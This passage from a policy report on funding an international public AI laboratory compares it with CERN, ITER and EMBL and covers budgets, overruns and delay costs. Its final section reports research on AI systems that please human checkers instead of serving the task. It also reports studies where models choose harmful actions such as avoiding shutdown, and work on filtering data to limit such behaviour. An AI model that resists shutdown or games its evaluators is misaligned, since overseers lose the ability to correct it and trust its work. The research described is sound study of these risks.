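Every ESA member pays into a compulsory science programme according to national income. Each government also decides how much, if anything, to put into optional programmes such as rockets and satellites that observe the Earth. ESA tries to place contracts with companies in each country roughly in proportion to what its government has paid. This policy, called fair return, makes large contributions much easier to defend in a national parliament.

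CERN uses a milder version. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines a return coefficient,

$$r_i = \frac{k_i}{c_i},$$

where $k_i$ is a state's percentage of the value of all supply contracts and $c_i$ its percentage of the budget. If Italy paid 9.6 per cent of the budget and its companies won 12 per cent of the contracts, its coefficient would be 1.25. CERN calls a member "poorly balanced" if it falls below 1. Since the shares must add up to the whole, one country can rise above 1 only if another falls below it, so somebody will always have grounds to complain.

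A domain-model laboratory could likewise let members pay only for the subjects they wanted. But the projects would share computers, engineers and security, so the treaty would need a compulsory programme to fund them. Otherwise, every government would wait for another to pay.

Fair return would work less well. About two-fifths of CFG's budget is for chips, and most of that would go to Nvidia, which has them made in Taiwan. No division of the remaining contracts could give every member back what it paid in. A country might raise its measured return by assembling servers, because CERN counts supplies as coming from the place of their "last major transformation". That would create some jobs but reduce dependence on Nvidia very little.

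CFG also objects that governments with too much influence over individual programmes might favour those that benefit their own industries. In AI, this could mean choosing a weaker research team because of the country it works in. That could be worse than buying a slightly overpriced magnet, which would still work, because the weaker team might produce nothing useful.

### Computing time as a contribution

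Computing time is the obvious thing for members to contribute in kind. Abecassis and colleagues want bridge powers to coordinate machines they already own or plan to build, including Germany's JUPITER and Alice Recoque, a French supercomputer due in 2026. They value these assets at more than €20 billion, counting only EU commitments. A government that has already bought a supercomputer could offer part of it without asking its parliament for new money.

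The members would have to agree on how much credit to give for an hour of chip time. If they credited €2 for an hour on one current chip, a country that lent 10,000 chips for a full year would earn about €175 million in credit, more than Germany would owe the domain-model laboratory. If chips twice as fast came out at the same price, an hour on the old ones should earn only €1. ITER can keep using 1989 prices because a magnet does the same job whenever it arrives. A laboratory that fixed the price of a chip-hour for ten years would give too much credit for obsolete chips.

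The value of contributed chips also depends on their location and availability, as well as their speed. Ten thousand chips in one building with fast connections can train a large model together, while 1,000 chips in each of ten countries often can't do so efficiently. Time that a national weather service can reclaim at short notice is worth even less. It would probably be fairest to credit governments for completed work, such as a finished training run on agreed terms, rather than for the hours they offer. Many domain models are small enough to fit on one national machine, so having chips spread across countries would be a smaller problem for a scientific laboratory than for CFG's.

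### Chips that age and staff who leave

CFG estimates that AI chips last four years on average. Replacing €13 billion worth of them every four years would cost about €3.25 billion a year at constant prices, not counting electricity or staff. That is more than twice CERN's whole annual budget. The first three years' funding would therefore be more like a first instalment than a one-off cost of building the laboratory.

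This also weakens the case for the rule that latecomers pay towards existing equipment, which is reasonable for a tunnel that physicists will use for decades. A country that joined an AI laboratory in its fifth year could fairly say that the original chips were worthless. But if it paid nothing for the early years, every government would have a reason to wait for others to join first. The entry fee should instead reflect things that keep their value, mainly the laboratory's cleaned-up data and its staff's experience.

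The laboratory would spend more on each employee than governments usually spend on a scientist. CFG budgets an average of €500,000 a year per employee. EMBL spends 67 per cent of its budget on staff, or about €120,000 for each full-time post, including students. CFG notes that public organisations often have rigid pay scales, while AI companies compete hard for the same people. Abecassis and colleagues also rely on "substantial salaries" and an inspiring mission to bring researchers home.

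By one count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to California years ago and may not want to return. It measures researchers' ties to those countries, so it is of little help to a finance ministry estimating what it would cost to recruit them.

Half of the domain-model laboratory's €500 million would pay for 500 people at CFG's average per person, or about 2,000 at EMBL's. A scientific laboratory could pay some staff at each level, because many of the people it needs are biologists, chemists and meteorologists who understand the data, and AI companies compete for fewer of them. The few hundred engineers who train the models would still be expensive. To keep them, a council of governments would have to accept that some earned more than the director-general.

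### Who would own the models?

Every ITER member receives all the scientific results and any intellectual property the project generates, whether it pays 9 per cent of the cost or 45. This is generous to the smaller contributors but takes nothing from the others, since the EU still has a reactor design after India gets a copy. The same is true of model weights. An AI treaty could give the laboratory legal ownership of them and every member a permanent free licence.

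The treaty should also say that ownership doesn't depend on whose computer trained the model. Otherwise a state that supplied computing time might claim the model, particularly after a quarrel. The treaty should also cover the laboratory's closure. CERN's convention divides any surplus among the remaining members in proportion to what they have paid. That rule is sensible for money and land but makes no sense for model weights, because every member can copy them.

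CFG's laboratory would earn income by licensing unpublished models to trusted companies, renting out spare computing capacity, and giving private funders of particular programmes part of the intellectual property. If licences brought in $R$ and the budget was $B$, the simplest arrangement would be for each state to pay $s_i(B-R)$. An income of €50 million a year would then save Germany about €10 million on the domain-model laboratory.

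Even €50 million might be optimistic. EMBL works closely with industry and signed 563 licences, collaborations and service agreements in 2025. Its technology transfer brought in €19.2 million, equal to about 5 per cent of its total income. A scientific laboratory that published its weights could expect less from licences, because companies would already have the weights. It could still charge them for support, computing or help adapting a model to their own data.

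Exclusive licences would bring in more money, but they would undermine the reason for a public laboratory. Taxpayers in 25 countries would have paid for a battery model that only one carmaker could use. That carmaker might well come from a country that had paid very little, which would be hard for a large contributor such as Germany to justify to its voters. A science-only laboratory would probably earn too little from licensing to make this dispute worthwhile.

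### Why pay for what others get free?

If the laboratory published its models, countries outside it could use them without contributing. EMBL already has this problem because anyone in the world can use its data resources, which receive about 122 million requests on an average day.

A government deciding whether to join could compare its bill with what it would lose by staying out:

$$m_i + p_i v_i > s_i B$$

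Here $s_i B$ is the state's bill, $m_i$ is the value of benefits that only members get, $v_i$ is the value of the published models to that state, and $p_i$ is the chance that the laboratory would fail to produce them without the state's money. A state acting only out of narrow self-interest should join if the left side is larger.

Germany has a good reason to join, because the laboratory might never start without its fifth of the budget. Estonia's absence would make no difference to the laboratory, but its bill for the domain models would be only about €840,000, which a few good research posts might justify. Mid-sized contributors would be harder to persuade. The Netherlands would owe €25 million and Poland nearly €17 million. Each could reasonably expect the project to go ahead without it, and would need something substantial in return.

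One reason for a government to pay for membership is influence over the laboratory's agenda. A member can argue for models of the crops its farmers grow or the seas around its coast, while a non-member has to take whatever the laboratory publishes. This influence is worth most to states with unusual scientific needs, but it is worth less in a council with 25 votes, where a single state can easily be outvoted.

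Member countries also gain trained people. At EMBL, 70 per cent of scientific visitors in 2025 came from member states, and more than 80 per cent of former staff and students whose location EMBL knows live in member or associate countries. Some of this would happen without membership, since EMBL's sites are all in Europe and people often go to laboratories near home. Still, if a Dutch engineer spends three years training models at a shared AI laboratory and then returns to Delft, the Netherlands gains expertise that a country can't get by downloading the models.

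Members could also get early access to the models. A six-month head start would be valuable in a fast-moving field, and CERN's duty to publish has no deadline. But the delay would keep useful models from scientists elsewhere, and members' researchers would object if they couldn't share them with foreign colleagues. Reserving the laboratory's computers for members seems better. The laboratory can share model weights with everyone at almost no cost, whereas computing time that one team uses is unavailable to others. Scientists in member countries could use that time to adapt the published models to their own problems.

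Some outsiders pay voluntarily. The United States is not a member of EMBL, but its National Institutes of Health supplied 15 per cent of EMBL's external grants in 2025, about €11 million, which is nearly as much as Spain's membership contribution. Britain, which hosts EMBL's bioinformatics institute, paid another €10.9 million on top of its normal share, including money for data infrastructure. So free-riding, though a real problem, is probably manageable at €500 million a year. CFG's laboratory could avoid much of the free-riding by keeping its best models for members, but it would then be much less like CERN.

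### When a member stops paying

A member of CERN loses its vote when its debt exceeds its contributions for the current and previous years combined, though the Council can let it keep voting if it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. EMBL's limit is similar, at two years' contributions. The members of either organization can expel a defaulter, and both require the same majority. These rules may be too lenient for an AI laboratory, because a government could withhold its money for half the working life of a set of chips before it lost its vote.

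If one government doesn't pay, the others can cover a small gap without much trouble. In June 2022, after Russia's invasion, CERN's Council waived the second half of that year's contribution from Ukraine, an associate member. The member states covered the 500,000 Swiss francs in proportion to their shares, and the Council later waived Ukraine's whole payment for 2023.

If state $d$ stops paying and the budget stays the same, every other state's share rises from $s_i$ to $s_i/(1-s_d)$. Without Germany, everyone else would pay about 26 per cent more. Britain would owe an extra €19 million a year for the domain-model laboratory, or an extra €426 million a year for CFG's. Britain might well leave too, which would raise France's bill further.

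A government that contributes computing time instead of money could switch off the machine halfway through a training run, and the laboratory might have nowhere else to finish it. Regular backups on another country's computers would save the work already done, if the members had agreed in advance to share the weights that way.

Once the laboratory had published its models, it would have few ways to punish a country that stopped paying. It could deny that country's scientists computing time and new posts, which is another reason to make those the main benefits of membership. It could also build up a reserve to cover the loss, as CERN's financial rules allow. To cover Germany's share for one year, the domain-model laboratory would need to save about €100 million, while CFG's laboratory would need to save more than CERN spends in a year.

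## Why do big international science projects overrun, and would this one?

A reserve would also have to cover the laboratory's own mistakes, which at some big science projects have cost far more than a missing member would. The cost to Europe of building the ITER fusion reactor has grown about sixfold since 2006, even after adjusting for inflation. An AI laboratory would avoid many of ITER's problems because it would buy its main equipment from companies that already make it. But if it aimed to match the best commercial models, delays would be a greater risk than higher costs.

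### Four plans for one reactor

When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €6 billion at 2008 prices and the reactor to start in 2016. They have changed the plan three times since. Each new plan is a baseline, which the ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) defines as a reference plan with an agreed scope, schedule and cost, against which managers measure progress.

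The EU pays five-elevenths of the construction cost and publishes its accounts, so its bill is the easiest to follow.

| Plan | First experiments | Europe's construction cost (2008 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 agreement | 2016 | €2.7 billion |
| 2010 baseline | 2019 | €6.6 billion |
| 2016 baseline | 2025 | About €12 billion |
| 2024 baseline | 2034 | €16.0 billion |

Within four years of the 2010 plan, EU auditors found Iter at least 30 months late and called its schedule unrealistic (Research Professional News, *Auditors warn of Iter cost increase*, 2014). By 2018, Europe's construction cost was 82 per cent above the 2010 figure (Research Professional News, *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns*, 2018). The latest figure is €16.0 billion (Fusion for Energy, *Final Accounts 2025*, 2026).

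ITER's main experiments, which use deuterium and tritium as fuel, are now due to start in 2039 instead of 2035, a delay of four years. The nine-year slip in the last row compares two different milestones. The 2016 plan scheduled "first plasma" for 2025, a brief, low-energy test with important parts still missing, which engineers would then have spent years adding. The 2024 plan drops that test and starts research in 2034 with a much more complete machine. It also moves the date for reaching full magnetic energy from 2033 to 2036.

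Managers had known since October 2020 that they could not meet the official 2025 date, but they did not propose a new baseline until June 2024.

The new plan also runs past the end of the ITER agreement, which expires in 2042. The European Court of Auditors noted in 2025 that the plan moves the end of the project from 2042 to 2059. The members can extend the agreement by ten years, to 2052, which is still seven years too early. A French decree requires the reactor to be in operation before April 2037, so a further delay of three years would need France's permission.

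ITER's progress has improved recently. In November 2026 engineers lowered the seventh of the reactor core's nine sections into place. Assembly is now six months ahead of the 2024 baseline schedule, according to 凤凰网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, and the last two sections should follow by mid-2027. The project also spent less than planned in 2024 and 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025).

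Those comparisons measure ITER against a plan that managers wrote in 2024, when they already knew about most of the problems, which makes it easier to stay ahead of schedule. Still, ITER didn't stay ahead of its earlier schedules, and the improvement seems real.

### What ITER will cost in total

There is no agreed figure for ITER's total cost. Pietro Barabaschi, its director-general, said in July 2024 that the latest delay would add €5 billion. He would not give a total, citing the "complexity" of contributions in kind, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Journalists often use €20 billion, as Dalton (2024) did two weeks earlier in *New Schedule For Delayed Fusion Project Sees Initial Operation In 2035*. In 2018 an official from the US Department of Energy told Congress that construction would cost $65 billion, more than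 twice ITER's own estimate.

The figures differ so much because ITER credits parts at fixed values instead of their actual cost. It can therefore record that China has delivered its magnets without learning what China paid for them.

Europe's accounts allow a rough check. Fusion for Energy expects construction to cost Europe €23.3 billion at 2025 prices. If the other members paid as much for each unit of credit as Europe does, the total would be

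$$\frac{23.3}{5/11} \approx €51 \text{ billion}.$$

This estimate is probably too high, because some members have cheaper factories, and Europe's figure includes its agency's running costs and an allowance for risks. But the total must be more than €20 billion at today's prices, since Europe's part alone is more than that.

Governments have only partly approved ITER's new baseline. In June 2024 the ITER Council told managers to use it as a working plan but did not formally adopt it. Barabaschi (2025) reported that the Council had since signalled its overall approval of the schedule and had approved the spending profile, but only to the end of 2028 and subject to agreement from national governments.

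An AI laboratory could avoid most of this confusion by requiring members to report what their contributions actually cost. Those costs would be easier to report for computing time than for reactor parts, because computing time has a market price.

### What went wrong at ITER

ITER's members agreed to a design that was not ready to build, and engineers kept changing it after factories had started work. Fusion for Energy calls these changes "a major problem" of recent years and says it is impossible to eliminate them. A change at the site in France goes first to the agency of the member responsible for the part, which then has to renegotiate with a manufacturer that already has a contract and faces no competition.

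The members also divided the work to suit their industries more than the machine. The vacuum vessel, the steel ring that contains the fusion reaction, consists of nine sectors that must fit together precisely. South Korea makes four and Europe five. Europe awarded its contract in 2010, and its first sector was ready in October 2024, according to Fusion for Energy's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026).

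A few months later, inspectors found two severe weld defects in another European sector, and workers had to cut two extra openings in its outer shell to repair them. Fusion for Energy admits that this could have jeopardised the entire baseline. The defects nearly delayed all seven members, but the manufacturers rearranged their work and kept to the schedule.

For years nobody had the power to sort out such problems quickly. The ITER Organization was responsible for the finished reactor, but the national agencies held most of the money and signed the contracts. An independent management assessment in 2013, led by the American laboratory director William Madia, severely criticised this arrangement. In 2015 the members gave a new director-general, Bernard Bigot, more authority and a central reserve fund. The fund now pays for design changes the organisation requests, so national agencies have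 less reason to resist them.

Some of ITER's trouble was bad luck, such as the pandemic, which shut factories and delayed shipping. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator also briefly halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. Some of the trouble came from attempting something new. ITER's reactor is almost ten times the size of any earlier one of its type, and its main set of magnets has a cold mass of more than 6,000 tonnes, compared with 370 tonnes for the previous record holder, in a detector at CERN.

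But the ITER Organization also admits that some of its planning was too optimistic. Low estimates help a project win approval, and the people who make them have often left by the time the full costs are due.

An AI laboratory would have fewer of these problems. Nvidia's chips are identical, and a technician can replace a failed one the same day. The closest equivalent to ITER's ill-fitting parts would be scientific data. If twenty countries supplied medical scans or soil records in different formats, the laboratory could spend years making them compatible, and the members might underestimate that work just as badly.

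### How CERN paid for the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's own overrun was much smaller. In March 2001 it asked each group working on the Large Hadron Collider to estimate the cost of finishing its part. The estimates were "worryingly high", according to CERN's *Message from the Director General Final costs to completion of LHC* (2001), and companies were also asking more than expected for the superconducting magnets. The project would exceed its budget by 850 million Swiss francs, an increase that Physics World put at 20 per cent.

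CERN had given itself little room for error. Germany had led a squeeze on the laboratory's budget in 1996, and staff had warned at the time that the collider's budget was draconian, according to Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike*. An external committee nevertheless blamed CERN's managers. Its recommendations included detailed spending records and a contingency for unexpected costs, according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success*. The committee's chair, Robert Aymar, was then running ITER and became CERN's director-general in 2004.

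Most of the extra money came from CERN's existing budget. CERN Courier reported that the laboratory shut down two older accelerators for all of 2005, moved staff to the collider and cut research on future machines. CERN also borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank. The committee accepted the damage to other research as "the price to pay" for the collider.

The collider started in September 2008, about three years late, and broke down nine days later because of a faulty electrical connection. It began regular collisions in late 2009, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

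CERN was able to absorb the overrun because it had a permanent budget and other programmes to cut. An AI laboratory that covered several sciences could do the same, though the teams working on crops or oceans might resent paying for another team's large model.

CERN could also wait, because no other laboratory was building a machine as powerful and the Higgs boson would still be there to find in 2012. When money was short, it kept its annual budget roughly level and took longer to build the machine. That was sensible for particle physics, but it would be close to the worst choice for a laboratory competing with OpenAI or Google.

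### The Super Collider's missing partners

CERN had no rival because the United States had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned 87-kilometre ring under Texas. The collider's estimated cost grew from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991, according to *Super Collider* (1993), a report by the US government's auditors, GAO.

The 1991 budget for the Superconducting Super Collider relied on $1.7 billion from other countries. By the autumn of 1992, the Department of Energy had received about $15 million in pledges, labour and materials from India, Russia and China. It was counting on Japan for most of the rest, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992). The money never came. The United States had chosen the site and the design before it sought partners, so it was asking Japan to help pay for an American machine.

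Managers were also slow to see how badly construction was going. Engineering and building work were on course to exceed their $1.25 billion baseline by $630 million, or about half, according to GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule*. The system meant to track such trends was not yet fully working. The department hoped to limit costs by removing or postponing components, which would have left physicists with a less capable machine.

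In June 1993, GAO auditors put the total cost of the Superconducting Super Collider at more than $11 billion. Congress had raised the cost by limiting what the project could spend each year. GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993) estimates that these limits alone would add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion, because a slower project pays its staff and overheads for longer.

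Congress cancelled the collider that October, after spending about $2 billion and digging more than 22 kilometres of tunnel. The department estimated that closing it down would cost $568 million, and Texas wanted another $539 million back, according to GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994). In 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider instead.

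This is a warning for Stanford's plan for MAIRI, which would also be an American institution seeking foreign partners. Allies would be more likely to pay for a laboratory they had helped design. A treaty laboratory has an advantage here, because its members agree on the site, the purpose and the shares before construction starts. But a treaty doesn't guarantee their contributions. FAIR, a particle accelerator in Darmstadt, had a treaty under which Russia was to contribute a large share in money and components. Germany stopped cooperating with Russia in 2022, and the remaining partners had to find other suppliers and build the facility in stages. They once hoped to start experiments in 2018 and now expect to start around 2028.

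### What the record predicts

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that 8.5 per cent finished on budget and on time, and only 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits.

Average cost overruns vary widely by type of project. Nuclear power stations overran their budgets by 120 per cent on average, information technology projects by 73 per cent, buildings by 62 per cent and solar farms by 1 per cent. Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so a crew that makes a mistake on the first row can correct it on the second, whereas a crew building a new type of reactor gets only one attempt.

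A minority of very large overruns also raises the averages for software and computing. About 18 per cent of IT projects overran by more than half, and those went over by 447 per cent on average. A typical IT project therefore overruns by much less than the average, but a government planning one still has to worry about a very large overrun.

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference-class forecasting, which builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Planners usually add up the tasks in front of them and forget how often similar plans have gone wrong. In a reference-class forecast, they instead gather a set of similar finished projects and record how far each one overran. They then choose a risk they can accept and raise their estimate to match:

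$$B = E\,(1 + u_p)$$

Here $E$ is the original estimate, $B$ is the budget, and $u_p$ is the overrun that a proportion $p$ of past projects stayed below. Britain's transport ministry adopted the method in 2004. For railways, it added 40 per cent to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 per cent for a four-in-five chance. A railway estimated at £1 billion would therefore need a budget of £1.57 billion to have a four-in-five chance.

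The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose which class of past projects to compare with. Juijn and colleagues priced a general-purpose laboratory at €31.5 billion. If only the €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power overran, at the average rate for building projects, and the chips, network and staff stayed on budget, the total would be about €35.5 billion. If the whole laboratory overran like an average IT project, it would cost €54.5 billion. Past projects can't show which estimate is right, because nobody has built a laboratory like this.

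I'd lean towards the lower figure for construction.

Building a data centre is more like building a solar farm than a reactor, because it consists of thousands of identical racks and many companies know how to build one. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI put 100,000 Nvidia chips into service in an old factory in Memphis about four months after starting work. A treaty laboratory would be slower, because it would have to hold public tenders, get permits and wait for a grid connection, but it wouldn't have to invent anything before switching on its computers.

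Projects that split the work between partners can also finish on time and within budget. Six American national laboratories each built part of the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee, which produces neutrons for studying materials. They finished in 2006, on schedule and within a budget of $1.4 billion. After early management trouble, the Department of Energy brought in a new director and revised the plan before most of the construction began. All six laboratories answered to that department, and a central office controlled the money, so a dispute over a late part didn't require negotiation between governments.

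Multinational projects can also stay near budget. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble, funded by about twenty countries, replaced its main X-ray machine for €150 million and reopened on time in 2020. It had experienced staff and worked in a building it already owned. The AI centres that CERN, EMBL and two other treaty laboratories have proposed to host would start with similar advantages.

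### The cost of being late

For a laboratory working on general-purpose AI, falling behind is a much bigger problem than paying more than planned for what it set out to buy. A laboratory that falls behind may stay on budget and still get something that matters less.

The cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), counting hardware and energy. Suppose that governments set aside enough money for one leading training run, and then start $d$ years late with the same budget. If costs grow by a factor of $g$ each year, the share of a leading run they can afford is

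$$f = \frac{1}{g^{d}}.$$

With $g = 2.4$, $f$ is 42 per cent after a one-year delay, 17 per cent (1/5.76) after two years, and 7 per cent after three years, which is how long CERN's collider was delayed.

The growth rate of these costs is uncertain. An alternative estimate, based on the price of rented computing, is 2.5-fold a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.1. Across that interval, a budget set to cover a leading run would cover only 10 to 23 per cent of one after a two-year delay. Growth could also slow as the sums become harder to finance. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and two more years of 2.4-fold annual growth would raise that to $38 billion.

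A sixth of the money also doesn't mean a sixth of the usefulness. Chips improve and researchers publish better methods, so the late model would probably be better than the one the governments originally planned, though further behind everyone else's. That would be a serious failure for CFG's laboratory, which is supposed to compete with the leading companies, and much worse than a 20 per cent overrun.

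A delay would matter much less to a laboratory building domain models than to one competing with companies like OpenAI. The European weather centre's forecasts don't get worse when OpenAI doubles its spending. If the centre had launched its AI system two years late, its members would have lost two years of better forecasts, but the same money would then have bought faster chips. The main danger for a scientific laboratory is that a company solves its problem first. If the company published the model, as DeepMind eventually did with AlphaFold 3 on restricted terms, scientists would still gain most of the benefit, though ministers might question whether the laboratory had been worth funding.

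Delay can also waste chips. CFG's laboratory would lose about €3.25 billion for every year its chips sat unused because the building wasn't ready. It should order them only when the power supply is nearly ready, even if that means a later place in Nvidia's queue.

### Which remedies would work for AI

Phased funding suits AI better than it suits accelerators because a laboratory that closed after its first phase would still leave behind trained models, cleaned-up data and some chips that could be sold, whereas a half-built collider, like the one abandoned in Texas, is useless. Members could commit money for four years at a time, roughly the life of the chips, and then decide whether the results justified another phase. They would have to guarantee the money within each phase. Congress's annual limits show what happens without such a guarantee. ITER had a milder version of the problem when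 the EU cut Fusion for Energy's 2021–2027 budget by €1.05 billion, or 19 per cent, partway through the period.

Paying in cash would remove one of ITER's worst difficulties, because the director could buy from whichever supplier was ready. Governments would also give up fewer contracts for their own companies than ITER's members would have, since much of the money would go to Nvidia either way. Members could reasonably contribute national supercomputers instead of cash, as long as teams can move their work to another machine when one is late. The laboratory would also need a central reserve from the start, and ITER's members took more than eight years to agree on one.

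Renting computers would do the most to prevent delay. It usually costs more per hour than owning them, but the premium could be well worth paying for a laboratory trying to keep up with the leading models. If renting cost 50 per cent more, a fixed budget would buy two-thirds of a leading training run immediately. If the laboratory instead spent a year building its own data centre, the same budget would buy only 42 per cent of a leading run by the time the centre opened. On these figures, renting is better than a one-year wait unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much as owning.

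Delay matters less for domain models, because waiting a year doesn't reduce what the money can do. A scientific laboratory with steady work for its chips might eventually save money by owning them, but it could start with rented machines or borrowed time on members' supercomputers and build its own data centre only once it knew how much computing its scientists used. The members could then estimate the cost of the data centre from several years of their own records, which ITER's founders never had for a reactor.

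Renting has a political drawback, since the largest suppliers are American and many of the laboratory's supporters want to depend on them less. A government could reasonably accept that dependence for weather or materials models that the laboratory intends to publish anyway, but it would be harder to accept for patient records or for models the members want to keep private.

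## Can an AI system be kept to science, and could outsiders check?

A science-only laboratory would need a rule about what its models may learn or do, whoever owned the computers. The rule would be easy to keep in particle physics or weather forecasting, where the data contain almost nothing about people, but very hard to keep for any model that learns from ordinary text. Developers can now remove a narrow subject from a model's training data at little cost, but in two recent cases someone with the model's weights could probably put the subject back for less than $100.

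### Three places to put the rule

The laboratory could restrict the training data, the finished model's abilities, or what people use the model for. A data rule would admit particle-collision records and keep out patient interviews. An ability rule would limit what the model can do, such as how well it predicts a person's beliefs. A use rule would let a chemist search for catalysts but not for nerve agents.

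A data rule is the easiest to follow, because the laboratory chooses the data. But it controls abilities only indirectly, since a model can work things out from permitted data. An ability rule addresses people's worries more directly, but compliance is much harder to test. A use rule restricts what users do with the model, so it works only while the laboratory controls access.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gives a reason for such restrictions other than deliberate deception. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network and people check the design. A design that looks good to them probably is good if the system knows nothing about people, but if it has learned what people approve of, the design may please the checkers more than it serves the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares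 for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

Kumar and Garrabrant also saw how hard it would be to keep information about people out of an AI system. A transport network is for people, so the task of designing one reveals something about them. Even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever set it.

### Which sciences separate cleanly?

Scientific papers are poor training data for a strictly science-only model, even when the science has nothing to do with people. A paper about alloys explains why the result matters, addresses objections that reviewers might raise and acknowledges its funders. A model trained to predict the text of such papers learns something about persuasion. Many recent papers also describe how the researchers used AI.

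Measurements are much safer than text, so the fields separate roughly as follows.

| Field | Likely training data | What it reveals about people | Could a strict rule work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle collisions | Simulated and recorded detector signals | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Weather | Measurements of the atmosphere | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Alloys and batteries | Laboratory measurements, simulations | Almost nothing | Yes, if the model reads no papers |
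| Mathematics | Proofs in a formal language such as Lean | A little about which problems interest people | Yes, without ordinary text |
| Proteins and genomes | Sequences and structures | Bodies, but not beliefs | Yes, though misuse is a serious risk |
| Pollution and farming | Sensor readings, satellite images | Daily and weekly routines | Mostly |
| Medicine | Scans, test results, doctors' notes | What patients say, fear and choose | Only for some scans and tests |
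| Psychology, economics, humanities | Surveys, texts, records of choices | People are the subject | No |

The pollution row shows why the rule would need a threshold. Nitrogen dioxide falls at weekends because there is less traffic, so a model of city air could learn a seven-day cycle that has no natural cause. Learning this cycle would hardly help the model deceive anyone. A sensible rule would allow such faint traces of human behaviour and exclude data that help a model predict what particular people think or do.

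The model that CERN is planning with Mistral is close to the simplest possible case, because CERN can list exactly what goes into its simulated data. CERN and Mistral hope their work will eventually serve other sciences, where the data will be messier.

A strict rule would exclude large parts of existing plans. RAISE would lose the social sciences and humanities, which ESF lists among its five pilot fields, and probably much of its medical work. The "conversational and agentic interfaces" that Koukoulopoulos wants would also break the rule, since such systems have to work out what their users want.

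Mathematicians could still have a system that takes a statement in Lean and returns a proof. They would have to translate the statement into Lean themselves or have a company's chatbot do it. If they used a chatbot, the laboratory's own model would comply with the rule, but they would be working with a combined system that contained a great deal of knowledge about people.

### What happens when developers remove a subject

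The best evidence that developers can remove a subject from a model's knowledge comes from an experiment with medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving knowledge of biology. They built a small program to label each word or word-piece in the training text as medical or not. They then trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights, either without training them to predict the medical words or with those words hidden.

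Removing the medical words made the largest model about as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". They were slightly worse at biology and no worse at other sciences.

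The experiment also shows that a model can learn from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Remarks about what people want and believe are far more common in English text than French phrases.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a more dangerous subject, biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered out related documents. Their simplest filter dropped every document with at least two suspicious terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the main collection. A second version passed some of the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which let harmless ones back in. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the models did about as well on unrelated subjects as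 a model trained on unfiltered text.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the kind of text it had removed. The models stayed well behind through as many as 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million word-pieces. That was more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, had withstood. It is still a small amount in absolute terms, and a later paper on protein models puts the cost of such a run at about $50.

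O'Brien and colleagues reply that finding good training text may cost an attacker more than the computing. The dataset they used cost over $200,000 to create, including its accompanying tests. This defence would not work for knowledge about people, because anyone can download novels and online arguments for free.

The filtered models also answered questions well about material they had not been trained on when the team gave them a relevant passage. Similarly, a model that can process text but was trained without information about its inspectors could get that information from a document that a user pasted in.

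### Removing people is a different problem

Nobody has yet trained a large language model on text without people in it, and it isn't clear what such text would be. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) suggests starting modestly, by training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" and comparing how well they reason about minds. But a story about someone looking for her keys in the wrong drawer teaches a model about false beliefs without using either word.

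Researchers have come closer to removing a model's knowledge of AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered most discussion of AI out of the training data, along with fictional machines like HAL 9000. Their filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training data. They then gave models trained with and without the filter scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding being shut down. On the main set of questions, a model trained on unfiltered data chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the one trained on filtered data.

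A third model did far better than either, choosing the harmful action only 9 per cent of the time. Tice and colleagues had kept all of its training data and added millions of artificial documents about AI systems behaving well. Ordinary safety training afterwards narrowed the differences between the models but did not remove them. For a laboratory that wants a conversational model, these results are a good argument for teaching it about well-behaved AI instead of trying to keep it ignorant of AI.

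The result is less informative about a strict science-only model. The filtered model still had basic knowledge of AI, and the questions measured which action it chose, not whether it could recognise a test or mislead the people running it.

Stopping a model from talking about itself wouldn't keep it to science either. Companies train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's claims about its own mind are separable from its ability to reason about other minds, so a chatbot that denies having feelings may still be very good at guessing a user's feelings.

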